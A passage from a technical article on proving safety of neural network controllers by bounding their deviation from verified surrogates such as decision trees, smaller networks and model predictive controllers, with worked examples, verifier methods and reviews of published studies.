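The test has to count every serious kind of harm, not only the one the proof covers, and include sensor faults and conditions the model leaves out. If the tree violates the proved property in a simulated run that meets all the assumptions, then the proof, the code or the simulator contains an error, and the developer has to find it before deploying the tree. If the tree does worse than the neural policy only outside the assumptions, a proof that covers a wider range of conditions, or a larger tree, may remove the difference. If neither does, the objection still applies to that machine.

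## Computing the largest difference between the two controllers

On some machines, no simple surrogate performs well enough to replace the network. Kohler and colleagues, for example, found no small tree that could control their simulated walking robot. The network must then stay in control, and a proof about the surrogate is useful only with a limit on how much the two controllers' actions can differ.

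Such a limit is a deviation bound, a number δ for which

|N(x) − s(x)| ≤ δ for every state x in a region R.

The smallest valid δ is the largest deviation that occurs anywhere in R. A method for computing δ may overestimate this maximum, which only makes the bound less useful, but must never underestimate it. If an action has several parts, such as the torques of several motors, δ usually limits the difference in each part.

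Engineers can measure the difference between the two controllers at many states and derive a bound on the largest difference from those measurements. To do this, they need a limit on how fast both controllers' actions change between the measured states, or they must accept a bound that holds only with high probability. They can instead analyse the two controllers mathematically over the whole region.

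### Choosing the region

The region must contain every state the closed loop can reach with the network in control, including states reached through permitted disturbances. In the earlier push example, the largest deviation on the region |x| ≤ 0.5 is 0, but a single push takes the state to 0.55, where that bound does not apply.

Engineers first choose a region and compute δ, the largest difference between the two controllers within it. They then use δ and the surrogate's proof to try to show that the system cannot leave the region under the network's control. If they can't show this, they enlarge the region and start again, although δ may also grow. The region never has to extend beyond the safe states, because a run that becomes unsafe passes only through safe states before the step at which it fails.

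If the network has inputs besides the state, such as the speed a driver has chosen, the region must also cover all their permitted values.

### Bounding a tree leaf by leaf

In a simple tree, the action is constant within each leaf's box, so the only unknown is what the network does there. The bound takes four steps:

1. Cut the leaf's box down to the part that lies in the region.
2. Run a network verifier on this part to get a lower limit l and an upper limit h for the network's output.
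3. Compare these limits with the leaf's action a. The deviation in the leaf is at most the larger of h − a and a − l.
4. Repeat this for every leaf and keep the largest result as δ.

Step 2 can be slow for a large network, but it concerns only a single decision, not a whole run.

On the region |x| ≤ 0.5, the largest difference between the network −0.7x and the earlier three-leaf tree is δ = 0.23. The tree pushes by 0.3 toward zero when |x| is above 0.1 and does nothing otherwise. In the leaf above 0.1, the tree's action is −0.3 and the network's output lies between −0.35 and −0.07, so they differ by 0.05 at one end of that range and 0.23 at the other. The leaf below −0.1 gives the same differences by symmetry. In the middle leaf, the network's output is within 0.07 of zero, so the two differ by at most 0.07. The largest difference occurs just outside the thresholds, where the tree pushes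 by 0.3 and the network by only about 0.07.

A tree with more leaves can follow the network more closely. If k leaves of equal width cover the region from −1 to 1, each is 2/k wide, and the network's output varies by 1.4/k within it. The best constant action for a leaf is the middle of that range, which is at most 0.7/k from the network's output. A bound of 0.05 therefore requires 14 leaves, with actions 0.65, 0.55 and so on down to −0.65. Leaves of unequal width would not reduce this number, because the network's output covers a range of 1.4 and each constant action can be within 0.05 of the output over only 0.1 of that range.

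### More state variables need many more leaves

Suppose there are d state variables, each between −1 and 1, and the network computes −0.7 times their sum. Within a box, its output varies by 0.7 times the sum of the box's side lengths. A bound of 0.05 on the difference between the controllers allows a variation of at most 0.1, so the side lengths can add up to at most 1/7. Among boxes with the same sum, a cube has the largest volume, so the smallest possible tree cuts every axis into 14d equal pieces.

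| State variables | Pieces per axis | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 28 | 784 |
| 3 | 42 | 74,088 |
| 4 | 56 | 9,834,496 |

This growth is partly because each extra variable widens the range of the network's output. But even if the network computes −0.7 times the average, which keeps the range at 1.4, four variables still require 14^4 = 38,416 leaves. The cart and pole system also has four state variables, and the tree that Schilling and colleagues proved safe on it for all time has five nodes. A tree that small can replace a network, but its output usually cannot stay close to the network's. Real networks may need fewer leaves than this example, since one leaf can cover a large area where the output barely changes, such as where a motor is at its limit.

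Using leaves that hold a linear formula instead of a fixed action (affine leaves) can greatly reduce the number of leaves needed. A single affine leaf reproduces −0.7x exactly, and the same is true of a linear function of any number of variables. If the network is slightly curved, say −0.7x + 0.2x² on the region from −1 to 1, constant actions still need 14 leaves for an error bound of 0.05, because the output again covers a range of 1.4. Two affine leaves split at zero give a bound of 0.025. Halving the width of an affine leaf divides its error on this curve by four, whereas halving the width of a constant leaf only roughly halves its error.

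### Bounding the difference instead of two ranges

With linear leaves, comparing the ranges of the two controllers gives poor bounds. Take one leaf with the formula −0.7x on the region from −1 to 1, and a network that computes the same function as

N(x) = −0.7·max(0, x) + 0.7·max(0, −x).

The true deviation is 0, but both outputs range from −0.7 to 0.7, so the ranges alone allow a deviation of up to 1.4. A verifier therefore has to bound the difference N(x) − s(x) as a single expression.

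*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier does this. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, z). The verifier bounds each unit's output between two straight lines. When z is between −1 and 1, for instance, max(0, z) lies between z/2 and (z + 1)/2. Substituting these lines for both units in the example shows that N(x) lies between −0.7x − 0.35 and −0.7x + 0.35. Subtracting the leaf's formula from these bounds shows that the network deviates from it by at most 0.35.

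If that bound is too loose, the verifier splits the box. For x between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so the network is exactly −0.7x. The network is also −0.7x on the other half, so one split lowers the bound to 0. Larger networks may need many splits, but a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

Every intermediate bound is valid, so an engineer can stop at any time. Extra computation is most useful on the leaf with the largest bound, since only that leaf determines δ. Splitting removes the verifier's overestimate but not the actual deviation. If the actual deviation is too large, the tree needs more or better leaves.

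The tool accepts only boxes as input regions. For any other shape, Li and colleagues enclose the shape in a box and check that every state in the box either lies outside the shape or meets the required condition. Trees whose tests compare two inputs have leaves that are not boxes, and the same approach works for them.

### The mixed-integer formulation

Another way to find the largest deviation is to write both controllers as constraints in a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU network fits this form because each unit is either on and outputs its input z, or off and outputs 0.

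Suppose the input z of a unit always lies between a negative number l and a positive number h. The output y = max(0, z) then follows from a variable b that is either 0 or 1 and four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ h·b
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − b)

If b is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y to equal z, and if b is 0, the first and third force y to equal 0. Repeating this for every unit describes the whole network without approximation. A tree gets one binary variable per leaf, exactly one of which must be 1. For a controller with a single action, the solver maximises N(x) − s(x) and, in a second run, s(x) − N(x). The larger result is the smallest valid δ, and the solver also returns a state where the deviation is that large. An engineer can add such states to the surrogate's training data.

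A network with 100 ReLUs has up to 2^100 (about 10^30) on/off patterns. To avoid trying them all, solvers first let each b take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easy problem whose maximum is at least as large as the true one. They then split this problem into two smaller branches, one with a chosen b fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1, solve both, and repeat. They discard any branch whose maximum is below a deviation they have already found. If a run reaches its time limit, the highest maximum among the remaining branches is still a valid δ.

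### A power converter with a proven controller

In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn applied this formulation to a neural network that copies a proven model predictive controller (MPC). For an MPC with linear physics and a quadratic objective, the conditions for an optimal plan can also be written into a mixed-integer program, with one extra 0-or-1 variable for each inequality constraint.

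Their sufficient condition for stability is that the largest deviation does not exceed the action error that the MPC can tolerate. If this holds, the network brings the state into a small set around the target, where a simple linear controller takes over and brings it to the target itself. The complete stability guarantee therefore applies to the network and the linear controller together.

They tested the method on a DC-DC power converter, a circuit that turns one voltage into another. The state consists of a current and a voltage, and the action is the duty cycle, the fraction of time a switch is on. They designed an MPC that tolerates errors of up to 0.1 in the duty cycle and trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on 5,000 of its decisions. The largest deviation between the network and the MPC was 0.073, which is within the tolerance, so the network keeps the current and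 voltage within their limits and brings the state into the small set.

A second network copied an ordinary MPC, which had no built-in tolerance for errors. The network's largest deviation was 0.24, almost a quarter of the duty cycle's full range. Schwan and colleagues still proved it stable near the target, which shows that a network can be stable even when it deviates a lot from a stable controller. Their proof uses a condition that does not involve δ. If the predicted cost of the MPC's best plan falls at every step while the network is in control, that cost serves as a Lyapunov function. Checking this condition requires a mixed-integer program with quadratic terms, which is generally harder to solve.

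The converter's microcontroller took between 22 and 27.5 microseconds to run the second network, well within the control cycle of 100 microseconds. Verification happens beforehand on a workstation, and it took exponentially longer as the number of layers and the number of units per layer grew. Verification time does not depend directly on the number of state variables, which is an advantage over trees with constant leaves. Schwan and colleagues found that computing the largest deviation was faster than checking the cost condition for small networks, but slower for larger ones.

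### What current verifiers can handle

The solver's speed depends partly on the limits l and h for each unit. If they are much wider than necessary, the easy problems with fractional b have maxima far above the true one, and the solver can discard few branches. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, measured the effect of tightening the limits. They trained 200 networks with 60 ReLUs each, 100 in each of two shapes, to copy an MPC for a system with four state variables, and gave the solver one hour per network to find the largest deviation.

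| Shape of the network | How they computed the limits | Average time for the limits | Networks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 10 | Simple intervals | 0.04 s | 67 of 100 |
| 6 layers of 10 | Exact optimisation | 5.47 s | 73 of 100 |
| 1 layer of 60 | Simple intervals | 0.0004 s | 19 of 100 |
| 1 layer of 60 | Exact optimisation | 0.26 s | 25 of 100 |

The better limits took only seconds to compute, but three quarters of the single-layer networks remained unsolved. Sosnin and Tsay suggest that much of the difficulty comes from the MPC's part of the program, which the limits do not affect. Their other experiment supports this. It bounded the states that a network can reach in four steps, which does not involve the MPC, and better limits raised the number of solved six-layer networks from 76 to 100. Using a tree surrogate also removes the MPC from the problem, so the figures in the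 table are probably too pessimistic for that case.

Verifiers based on linear bounds now handle a wider range of networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on up to 25 sets of problems. Tools gained 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each incorrect one. The winner was alpha-beta-CROWN, which Li and colleagues describe. It uses mixed-integer programs only for smaller networks and otherwise relies on linear bounds and splitting. It also supports smooth units and expressions that combine several networks with a model of the physics. Mixed-integer linear programs cannot represent smooth curves exactly. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding errors, so it may suit an engineer who needs a bound that rounding cannot invalidate.

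These tools have no fixed limit on network size. The difficulty depends on the size of the box and the number of units that can switch on or off within it. The network may be easy to bound in one leaf and too hard to bound in another, but computing δ requires a bound for every leaf that overlaps the region.

### Guaranteed model reduction

The surrogate can also be a smaller network. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) bounds the deviation between a large network and a small one by merging them into a single network. The merged network feeds the same input to both and adds layers that pass the small network's values along unchanged until both have the same depth. A last layer subtracts one output from the other, so an ordinary network verifier can bound the deviation by bounding the merged network's output.

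The method was tested on 27 of the early ACAS Xu networks, each with six layers of 50 units. Each network was distilled into a copy with two layers of 10 units, and the deviation between the two was bounded. A single-step safety property was then checked on the copy, with the deviation bound as the margin for error. This established the property for 18 of the original networks, all with deviation bounds of at most 0.0254. The other nine remained undecided, although six of them do have the property. Those six had bounds of at least 0.0369.

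Using the copies reduced the total checking time only from about 37 minutes to about 30, based on the sum of the published times. Checking a copy took at most 1.3 seconds, compared with up to 504 seconds for an original, but the nine undecided networks still needed the full check, and these included the slowest ones. The totals exclude the time for computing the deviation bounds, which requires analysing a merged network that contains the entire original.

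The method makes more sense when engineers can compute the bound once and use it many times. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Shao, 2023) applies it to a car's cruise control over 300 control cycles. The paper reduces a network with five layers of 20 units to one with two layers of five units, whose acceleration command differs from the original's by at most 1.0234. At each cycle, Xiang and Shao computed the range of the small network's output and widened it to cover the original network's output. The whole reachability computation took 1.1 seconds instead of 12.4.

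The paper's algorithm mistakenly widens the small network's output range by only half of the largest deviation. If the small network outputs 0 and the original outputs 1.0234, a margin of 0.5117 does not reach the original's output. Using the full deviation would fix the method, but the published reachable set lacks the guarantee that the paper describes.

Other methods control the error while constructing the smaller network. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) removes units that contribute little to the next layer and includes the resulting error in that layer's constants, so an engineer can trade accuracy for a smaller network. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) describes reductions that leave the network's function unchanged. Because these reductions can shrink a network by only a limited amount, the paper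 also defines an approximate version and quantifies how far the reduced network deviates from the original. *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees* (2021) uses an upper bound on the error to measure how well the small network approximates the large one.

### Why discrete actions defeat this approach

A deviation bound works poorly when the controllers choose among a few fixed actions. In the system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), suppose the only actions are −0.3 and 0.3. The surrogate chooses −0.3 when x is above 0 and 0.3 otherwise. The network uses the same rule with a threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.

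The two controllers disagree only for x between 0 and 0.01, which is 1% of the region |x| ≤ 0.5. In that strip the deviation is 0.6, the full gap between the two actions, so the smallest valid δ is 0.6. Moving the network's threshold to 0.0001 would raise the agreement from 99% to 99.99% of the region but leave δ at 0.6. δ would be 0 if the controllers agreed everywhere, and it is 0.6 otherwise.

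A δ of 0.6 is too large for a useful proof. If an error of that size could occur anywhere, it could take the state from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 1.38, past the safety limit of 1. Yet the network is safe, and even at its threshold, where it pushes in the opposite direction from the surrogate, the state only moves from 0.01 to 0.312. The bound is too pessimistic because it leaves out where the disagreement occurs, which is only in states where both actions are safe.

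With several state variables, a tree with single-input tests usually can't match the network in every state. If the network switches actions along a diagonal line, the tree can only approximate that line with steps, so the two controllers always disagree in some states near it. Adding leaves shrinks the area of disagreement but does not reduce δ.

Networks with continuous actions have a milder form of this problem if their output changes steeply. Suppose the network's output falls from 0.3 to −0.3 between x = 0 and x = 0.01. A tree that switches at 0 still deviates by up to 0.6, but here extra leaves help, and six constant leaves within that strip reduce the deviation to 0.05.

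If two networks each score every action and choose the best, we can bound the difference between their scores. Xiang and Shao did this for ACAS Xu, where the networks score the five instructions. But a small difference in scores can still change the instruction. If every score differs by at most 0.02, the two networks are certain to agree only where the best score leads the second best by more than 0.04. Where the lead is smaller, one network may choose a left turn and the other a right turn.

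## Carrying the proof over by treating the difference as a disturbance

To turn a deviation bound into a safety proof for the network, an engineer can describe the network as the surrogate with a small error added to each action:

N(x) = s(x) + d(x), where d(x) = N(x) − s(x).

This is only a rewriting, so it holds for any two controllers. If the surrogate's safety proof holds for every action error up to the deviation bound, it also covers the network, because the network's actions differ from the surrogate's by no more than that bound.

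### The transfer theorem

Let f(x, u) be the state one step after the machine takes action u in state x. Suppose there are a set S of states and a margin e such that:

1. S contains every allowed starting state and no unsafe state;
2. for every x in S and every action error d with |d| ≤ e, the next state f(x, s(x) + d) is in S;
3. |N(x) − s(x)| ≤ e for every x in S.

Then the closed loop with the network never leaves S, so the network is safe for all time.

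The first two conditions involve only the surrogate. They are the usual conditions for an invariant set, except that the set must remain invariant despite errors in the action. Condition 3 requires a deviation bound on S that is no larger than the margin.

The proof is by induction. The network's run starts in S, by condition 1. Suppose that at step t it is in a state x in S. By condition 3, the network's action there is s(x) + d for some d of size at most e. By condition 2, every such action leads to a state in S, so the run is still in S at step t + 1.

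If the machine also faces disturbances such as wind, condition 2 must hold for every combination of a permitted disturbance and an action error. If the proof covers only a fixed number of steps, a sequence of sets replaces S, and condition 2 must require each step to take the state from one set into the next.

### Why the argument is not circular

An engineer can check conditions 2 and 3 for every state in S without knowing which of those states the network will visit, because the conditions concern single states and single actions. The deviation bound holds only in S, but at each step the proof applies it only to the current state, which the previous step has already shown to be in S. The proof therefore doesn't have to assume in advance that the network stays in S.

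Computing the deviation on the surrogate's reachable set and assuming that the network stays there would be circular. For instance, the network from the push example outputs 0 beyond |x| = 0.5. With gusts of up to 0.3 at every step, the surrogate needs a set at least as large as |x| ≤ 0.6, where the deviation reaches 0.42. The next state could then be as far out as 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.42 = 1.02, so condition 2 fails. Enlarging S doesn't help, because the deviation grows with it.

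### The worked example with action errors

With an action error d, the surrogate u = −0.7x gives

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.7x(t) + d = 0.5x(t) + d,

so |x(t+1)| is at most 0.5|x(t)| + e. Take S to be all the safe states, |x| ≤ 1. The next state is then at most 0.5 + e from zero, so condition 2 holds if e is at most 0.5. Any network whose action stays within 0.5 of the surrogate's on this set is safe.

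Applying the inequality repeatedly also shows where the state ends up:

|x(t)| ≤ 0.5^t·|x(0)| + e(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) ≤ 0.5^t·|x(0)| + 2e.

The first term vanishes, and the state settles within 2e of zero, which is 0.1 for a deviation bound of 0.05. The state may never get closer, since a constant error of 0.05 would hold it at exactly 0.1.

The network −0.4x deviates from the surrogate by at most 0.3 on this set, so the theorem proves it safe. The network −0.1x deviates by up to 0.6, so the theorem does not apply, and this network is unsafe. The theorem also does not apply to −1.5x, which deviates by up to 0.8, even though this network multiplies the state by −0.3 and so brings it to zero faster than the surrogate does. A network that fails the test may still be safe, because the deviation bound measures the size of the difference but not its direction.

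### Comparing margin and deviation state by state

A single bound on the deviation over the whole set can be too crude to prove safety. Suppose the surrogate is the earlier three-leaf tree and the network is −0.7x. On the set |x| ≤ 0.5, the tree keeps the next state within 0.3 of zero, which leaves a margin of 0.2. The largest deviation between the two controllers is 0.23, which exceeds that margin, so the theorem does not apply even though both controllers are safe.

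The margin is smallest and the deviation largest in different places. At x = 0.5 the margin is 0.2, but the network deviates by only 0.05. Just above x = 0.1 the network deviates by 0.23, but the tree moves the state to about −0.18, which leaves a margin of 0.32. Splitting the outer leaves at 0.3 is enough to complete the proof:

| Distance of the state from zero | Next distance with the tree, at most | Deviation, at most | Next distance with the network, at most |
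|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Every value in the last column is below 0.5, so the network stays in the set. The induction still works because each step uses only the margin and the deviation at the current state. An engineer whose deviation bound is slightly too large should therefore try this before training a new surrogate.

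### Why the proof must use the surrogate's feedback

The state settles within 2e because the surrogate's feedback halves the effect of each error at every later step. Leaving the feedback out of the calculation makes the bound useless. Suppose an engineer writes down the surrogate's next 20 actions as a fixed list and asks how far action errors of up to e can take the state from the planned path. A fixed list contains no corrections, so each step multiplies the gap by the uncontrolled growth factor of 1.2 and adds up to e. After 20 steps the gap can be

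e(1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2^19) = e(1.2^20 − 1)/0.2 ≈ 187e.

With e = 0.05, this is 9.3, far beyond the safety limit of 1. To keep the gap below 0.5, the deviation would have to be below 0.0027.

Treating the physics and the surrogate separately gives an even worse bound. If two states differ by g, the physics contributes a difference of 1.2g to the next states and the surrogate's action contributes 0.7g. Adding these sizes gives a growth factor of 1.9. But the two contributions have opposite signs, so the true factor is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5.

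| Steps | With feedback (factor 0.5) | Fixed list of actions (factor 1.2) | Sizes added (factor 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e | e | e |
| 5 | 1.9e | 7.4e | 26e |
| 10 | 2.0e | 26e | 680e |
| 20 | 2.0e | 187e | 418,000e |

The first column stays bounded because the closed loop with the surrogate is contracting, which means it brings any two states closer together. A transfer proof has to use this contraction. Condition 2 uses it automatically, because it applies the surrogate's action in every state. With several state variables, the ordinary distance between two states may grow for a few steps before it shrinks. In that case, engineers look for another measure of distance that shrinks at every step.

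### Barrier functions with a margin

Suppose the surrogate's proof uses a barrier function B that is negative inside the invariant set and at most −m after one step from anywhere in the set. Suppose also that changing the action by one unit changes B at the next state by at most L. With an action error of up to δ, B at the next state is at most −m + Lδ, so the network keeps the system in the set if Lδ ≤ m. In the worked example, B(x) = |x| − 1 gives m = 0.5 and L = 1, so the condition is again that the deviation is at most 0.5.

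In continuous time, the proof limits how fast B can rise. A common condition is dB/dt ≤ −aB for some positive number a, which allows B to rise inside the set but not at its boundary. If one unit of action changes the rate dB/dt by at most L, the network satisfies only

dB/dt ≤ −aB + Lδ.

B can now rise above zero, but no higher than Lδ/a. With a = 2, L = 1 and δ = 0.1, B stays below 0.05, so the network keeps the state in a set slightly larger than the original. To keep the state in the original set, the surrogate has to satisfy the stricter condition dB/dt ≤ −aB − m, with m at least Lδ.

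Control theorists call this gradual loss of the guarantee input-to-state safety. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) defines barrier functions for it, and *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) adds the disturbance to the controller's output, which is where a deviation enters. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) finds that the set in a pendulum example expands by εδ²/(4a), where ε is a tuning value. With ε fixed, halving the disturbance reduces the expansion to a quarter. The square appears because the controller keeps a larger margin wherever its action has more influence on the barrier.

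When the disturbance is a deviation, the larger set must also contain no unsafe states, and the deviation bound must hold throughout that set. The second condition is easy to miss because these papers assume that the disturbance is always bounded, whereas a deviation bound covers only the region for which it was computed.

Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, apply the same reasoning to a network that copies a controller with barrier and stability guarantees. If the copying error stays below a fixed size on the region of interest, the closed loop remains close to safe and stable. In their simulation, a point must reach a target in a plane with three round obstacles. From the chosen starts, the network avoided the obstacles but settled only near the target, much as the state in the worked example settles within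 2e of zero. The exact controller converged to the target. Mestres and colleagues did not prove an error bound for their network, so the simulation illustrates the theory but guarantees nothing about other starts.

### A predictive controller with room for copying errors

Alsmeier and colleagues, as noted earlier, choose the margin first and build it into the model predictive controller (MPC) that their network copies.

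Their main example is a simulated chemical reactor. The state consists of four concentrations, each of which must stay between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre. The action is the concentration of one ingredient in the feed, between 1.0 and 1.5. They allow the network to deviate from the MPC by up to 0.05, a tenth of the action's range.

They make room for such errors by constraint tightening. The planned actions stay 0.05 away from the real limits, so the network's action is always permitted. The planned states have to stay away from their limits too. An action error of 0.05 shifts the next state by at most 0.0025, and other disturbances add up to 0.001. The physics can multiply an existing gap by 1.11 per step. The real state n steps ahead can therefore differ from the plan by up to

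0.0035 × (1.11^n − 1)/0.11,

and the plan has to keep that distance from every limit. The MPC plans 10 steps ahead. At the ninth step the distance is about 0.05 on each side, which takes up a quarter of each concentration's range.

This repeats the calculation for a fixed list of actions, with 1.11 in place of 1.2. The guarantee still holds, because the MPC makes a new plan at every step and the theory shows that a valid plan always exists at the next step. But it does restrict what the controller can do, more so for longer plans.

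A second example, a drone that moves only up and down, shows how severe this can get. The growth factor is 1.05, the plan covers 30 steps, and the network's thrust may be off by up to 3 newtons in a range from −30 to 30. By the last step, the tightening removes 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the velocity range. By the same formula, it would remove the whole velocity range 46 steps ahead. Alsmeier and colleagues note that a second feedback controller that steers the drone back toward its plan could keep the tightening bounded if it makes the closed loop contracting.

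### From training samples to an error bound

The network must then actually stay within 0.05 of the MPC, including in states that are not in the training data. Alsmeier and colleagues prove this with Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast each controller's action can change as the state changes. For a state x, let z be a training sample at distance r. Between x and z, the MPC's action changes by at most its Lipschitz constant times r, and likewise for the network. At z itself, the two differ by at most the largest training error. Adding these up gives

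deviation at x ≤ (L_MPC + L_network)·r + largest training error.

For the reactor, the constants are 3.15 for the MPC and 3.5 for the network, and the design allows a training error of 0.01. The bound stays below 0.05 if every state has a sample within (0.05 − 0.01)/(3.15 + 3.5) = 0.006. Covering the four-dimensional region this densely took 6.4 million samples. Halving the distance would take about 16 times as many, or roughly 100 million, so the method suits systems with few state variables.

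After training, the largest error on the samples was 0.0014, which lowers the guaranteed bound to about 0.041. In 100 simulated runs of 160 steps each, no run violated a limit, and the largest deviation was 0.00086, nearly 50 times smaller than the bound. The bound is loose because it assumes that the two controllers may change at their maximum rates in opposite directions between samples, while a well-trained copy changes in roughly the same way as the original. A solver that compares the two controllers directly does not need this assumption. Hertneck and colleagues had earlier copied a robust MPC in a similar way, but checked the error bound statistically instead.

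The sampling bound also works for a tree surrogate, as long as x and z lie in the same leaf. The tree's action is constant there, so its Lipschitz constant is 0 and only the network's matters. A sample from a neighbouring leaf can't be used, because the tree's action may jump at the boundary.

### Gaps in the reactor's guarantee

The theorem is correct, but several of the numbers used to apply it to the reactor are estimates. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the MPC's Lipschitz constant by measuring its slope at 10,000 points. The largest slope in a sample can be smaller than the true maximum, so the true constant may exceed their estimate of 3.15. With the trained network's actual figures, the bound stays below 0.05 for any constant up to about 4.6, which leaves some room for error. The network's own limit of 3.5 is proven, because the researchers calculate it from the network's weights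 and scale the weights down during training whenever it gets too large.

They also estimated the invariant set numerically, by testing the MPC at 194,481 grid points and keeping 60,626 of them. Neighbouring points are 0.02 apart in each concentration, more than three times the covering distance, and the test proves nothing about the states between them. The reactor's growth factor of 1.11 is also an estimate.

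A further gap would remain even if all these constants were exact. An MPC can switch from one formula to another when a different limit becomes active, and its action may jump at the switch. The theorem therefore requires that the nearby sample lie in the same neighbourhood as x, where the MPC's action changes smoothly. Dense samples alone do not ensure this. If the MPC acts quite differently in a strip of states only 0.002 wide, every state in the strip could have a sample within 0.006 and yet none inside the strip, so the network would never learn the different action. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on this condition and that the sampling density must be tuned.

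Their earlier study, *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, avoids the condition by assuming one Lipschitz constant for the whole region, though it notes that a general nonlinear MPC may not have one. The newer theorem guarantees safety only with probability one, because it relies on random noise to keep the state away from a few points where the MPC's action may not change smoothly.

The reactor example is therefore strong numerical evidence for the copy's safety, but not a complete proof. An assessor would also need a guaranteed upper limit on the MPC's slope, a verified invariant set, and a check that every state in the region has a close enough sample in the same smooth part.

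### Polynomials and linear models with an error interval

Tools that verify a neural network in closed loop often use the same idea internally. They replace the network with a simpler formula p(x) and compute an error ε such that

N(x) = p(x) + d, with |d| ≤ ε,

for every x in the current set. They then compute the reachable set for p with all errors up to ε. The formula serves as a temporary surrogate that nobody intends to deploy.

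The formula has to depend on the state, because an output range alone leaves out the feedback. Suppose a tool replaces the network −0.7x with only its output range, which is −0.35 to 0.35 for |x| ≤ 0.5. The next state could then reach 0.6 + 0.35 = 0.95, and one step later the enclosure extends past 1, which is a false alarm. With the formula p(x) = −0.7x and an error of 0.01, the next state is within 0.26 of zero.

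In *Cocktail*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) combined several controllers into one, distilled the combination into a single network, and approximated that network with polynomials for verification. They added the approximation error to the external disturbance and computed an invariant set for an oscillator with two state variables. The computation took about 32 minutes for a network trained so that its output changes slowly with its input (Lipschitz constant 7.6), and about 11 hours for one from ordinary distillation (Lipschitz constant 20.5). A steeper network needs polynomials of higher degree and more pieces. Even with these, the ordinarily distilled network had a slightly larger approximation error and a more conservative invariant set. The proof covers only the distilled network. Extending it to the original combination would require a bound on the deviation between the two, which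 Wang and colleagues did not compute.

Some tools keep only a linear formula. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes sets of states with such formulas and encloses the higher-order error in an interval, because calculations of a fixed size run well on graphics processors. In the cruise-control study by Xiang and Shao, the smaller network serves as the formula.

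The error bound must hold over the whole current set, and a formula that is accurate at the centre can be very poor farther out. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, give the example of 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1. Most tools use Taylor polynomials, which match a function as closely as possible at one point. With a Taylor polynomial of degree 10, the enclosure is about 30 million times wider than the true range, and a higher degree makes it worse. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree approximates the function over the whole interval and gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range. In their closed-loop tests, this change alone was enough to prove safety in some cases that had been undecided. Their soundness proof is the same induction as above, with a new enclosure at each step.

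*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) addresses a difficulty that does not arise in the discrete-time induction. The paper analyses an aircraft that taxis along a runway while a network steers it continuously from camera images. It divides the possible positions and headings into cells and fits a linear formula with an error interval for each cell. But the aircraft can leave a cell partway through a time step, and the formula may not hold outside it. The reachable set is needed to find how far the aircraft drifts, but computing that set requires a formula that is valid wherever the aircraft might drift.

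They solved this by guessing a region and then checking the guess:

1. Simulate some runs from the cell and enclose them in a region.
2. Enlarge the region by a safety factor and fit the formula and its error interval on all of it.
3. Compute the reachable set during the time step with this formula.
4. If the set lies inside the region, accept the result. Otherwise enlarge the region and repeat.

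The simulations only suggest where to look, and the containment check in step 4 justifies using the formula. The result still depends on the error intervals, which a network verifier has to confirm, and ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues report that existing verifiers had difficulty with some of these checks. The analysis covers only the camera images that a second network generated from the aircraft's position and heading, not everything a real camera might record.

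### Bounding the gap between two closed loops

Another approach is to bound how far the network's run can stray from a trusted controller's run. Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, compare a closed loop containing a network with an ideal reference loop that starts in the same state. If the network is in state x and the reference loop in state y, their actions differ by

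N(x) − s(y) = [N(x) − N(y)] + [N(y) − s(y)].

The second bracket is the deviation evaluated at the reference loop's state. The keep-close approach therefore needs a deviation bound only at states reached under the trusted controller, whereas the transfer theorem needs one at every state the network might reach. The keep-close approach also requires limits on the network's slope between the two states, and a proof that the loop with the network's own feedback keeps the gap between those states small. For a large network, this can be harder than obtaining the wider deviation bound.

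For a simulated one-joint robot arm, Zenati and colleagues calculated that the gap between the two loops is at most 12% of the reference loop's output. For a simulated Mars lander, the limits were 10% to 20% for the three position coordinates and 1% to 2.5% for the three velocities.

These percentages compare totals based on squared values added up over the whole run, and do not limit the gap at each moment. If the reference arm holds an angle of 1 radian for 100 seconds, a total gap of 12% would still allow the other arm to be off by 1.2 radians for a full second, which could be enough to hit something. The paper also contains a theorem about the largest gap at any moment, but the software it used could not compute that bound. The paper also takes its limit on the arm controller's deviation from a plot of the two controllers, so that limit is unproven.

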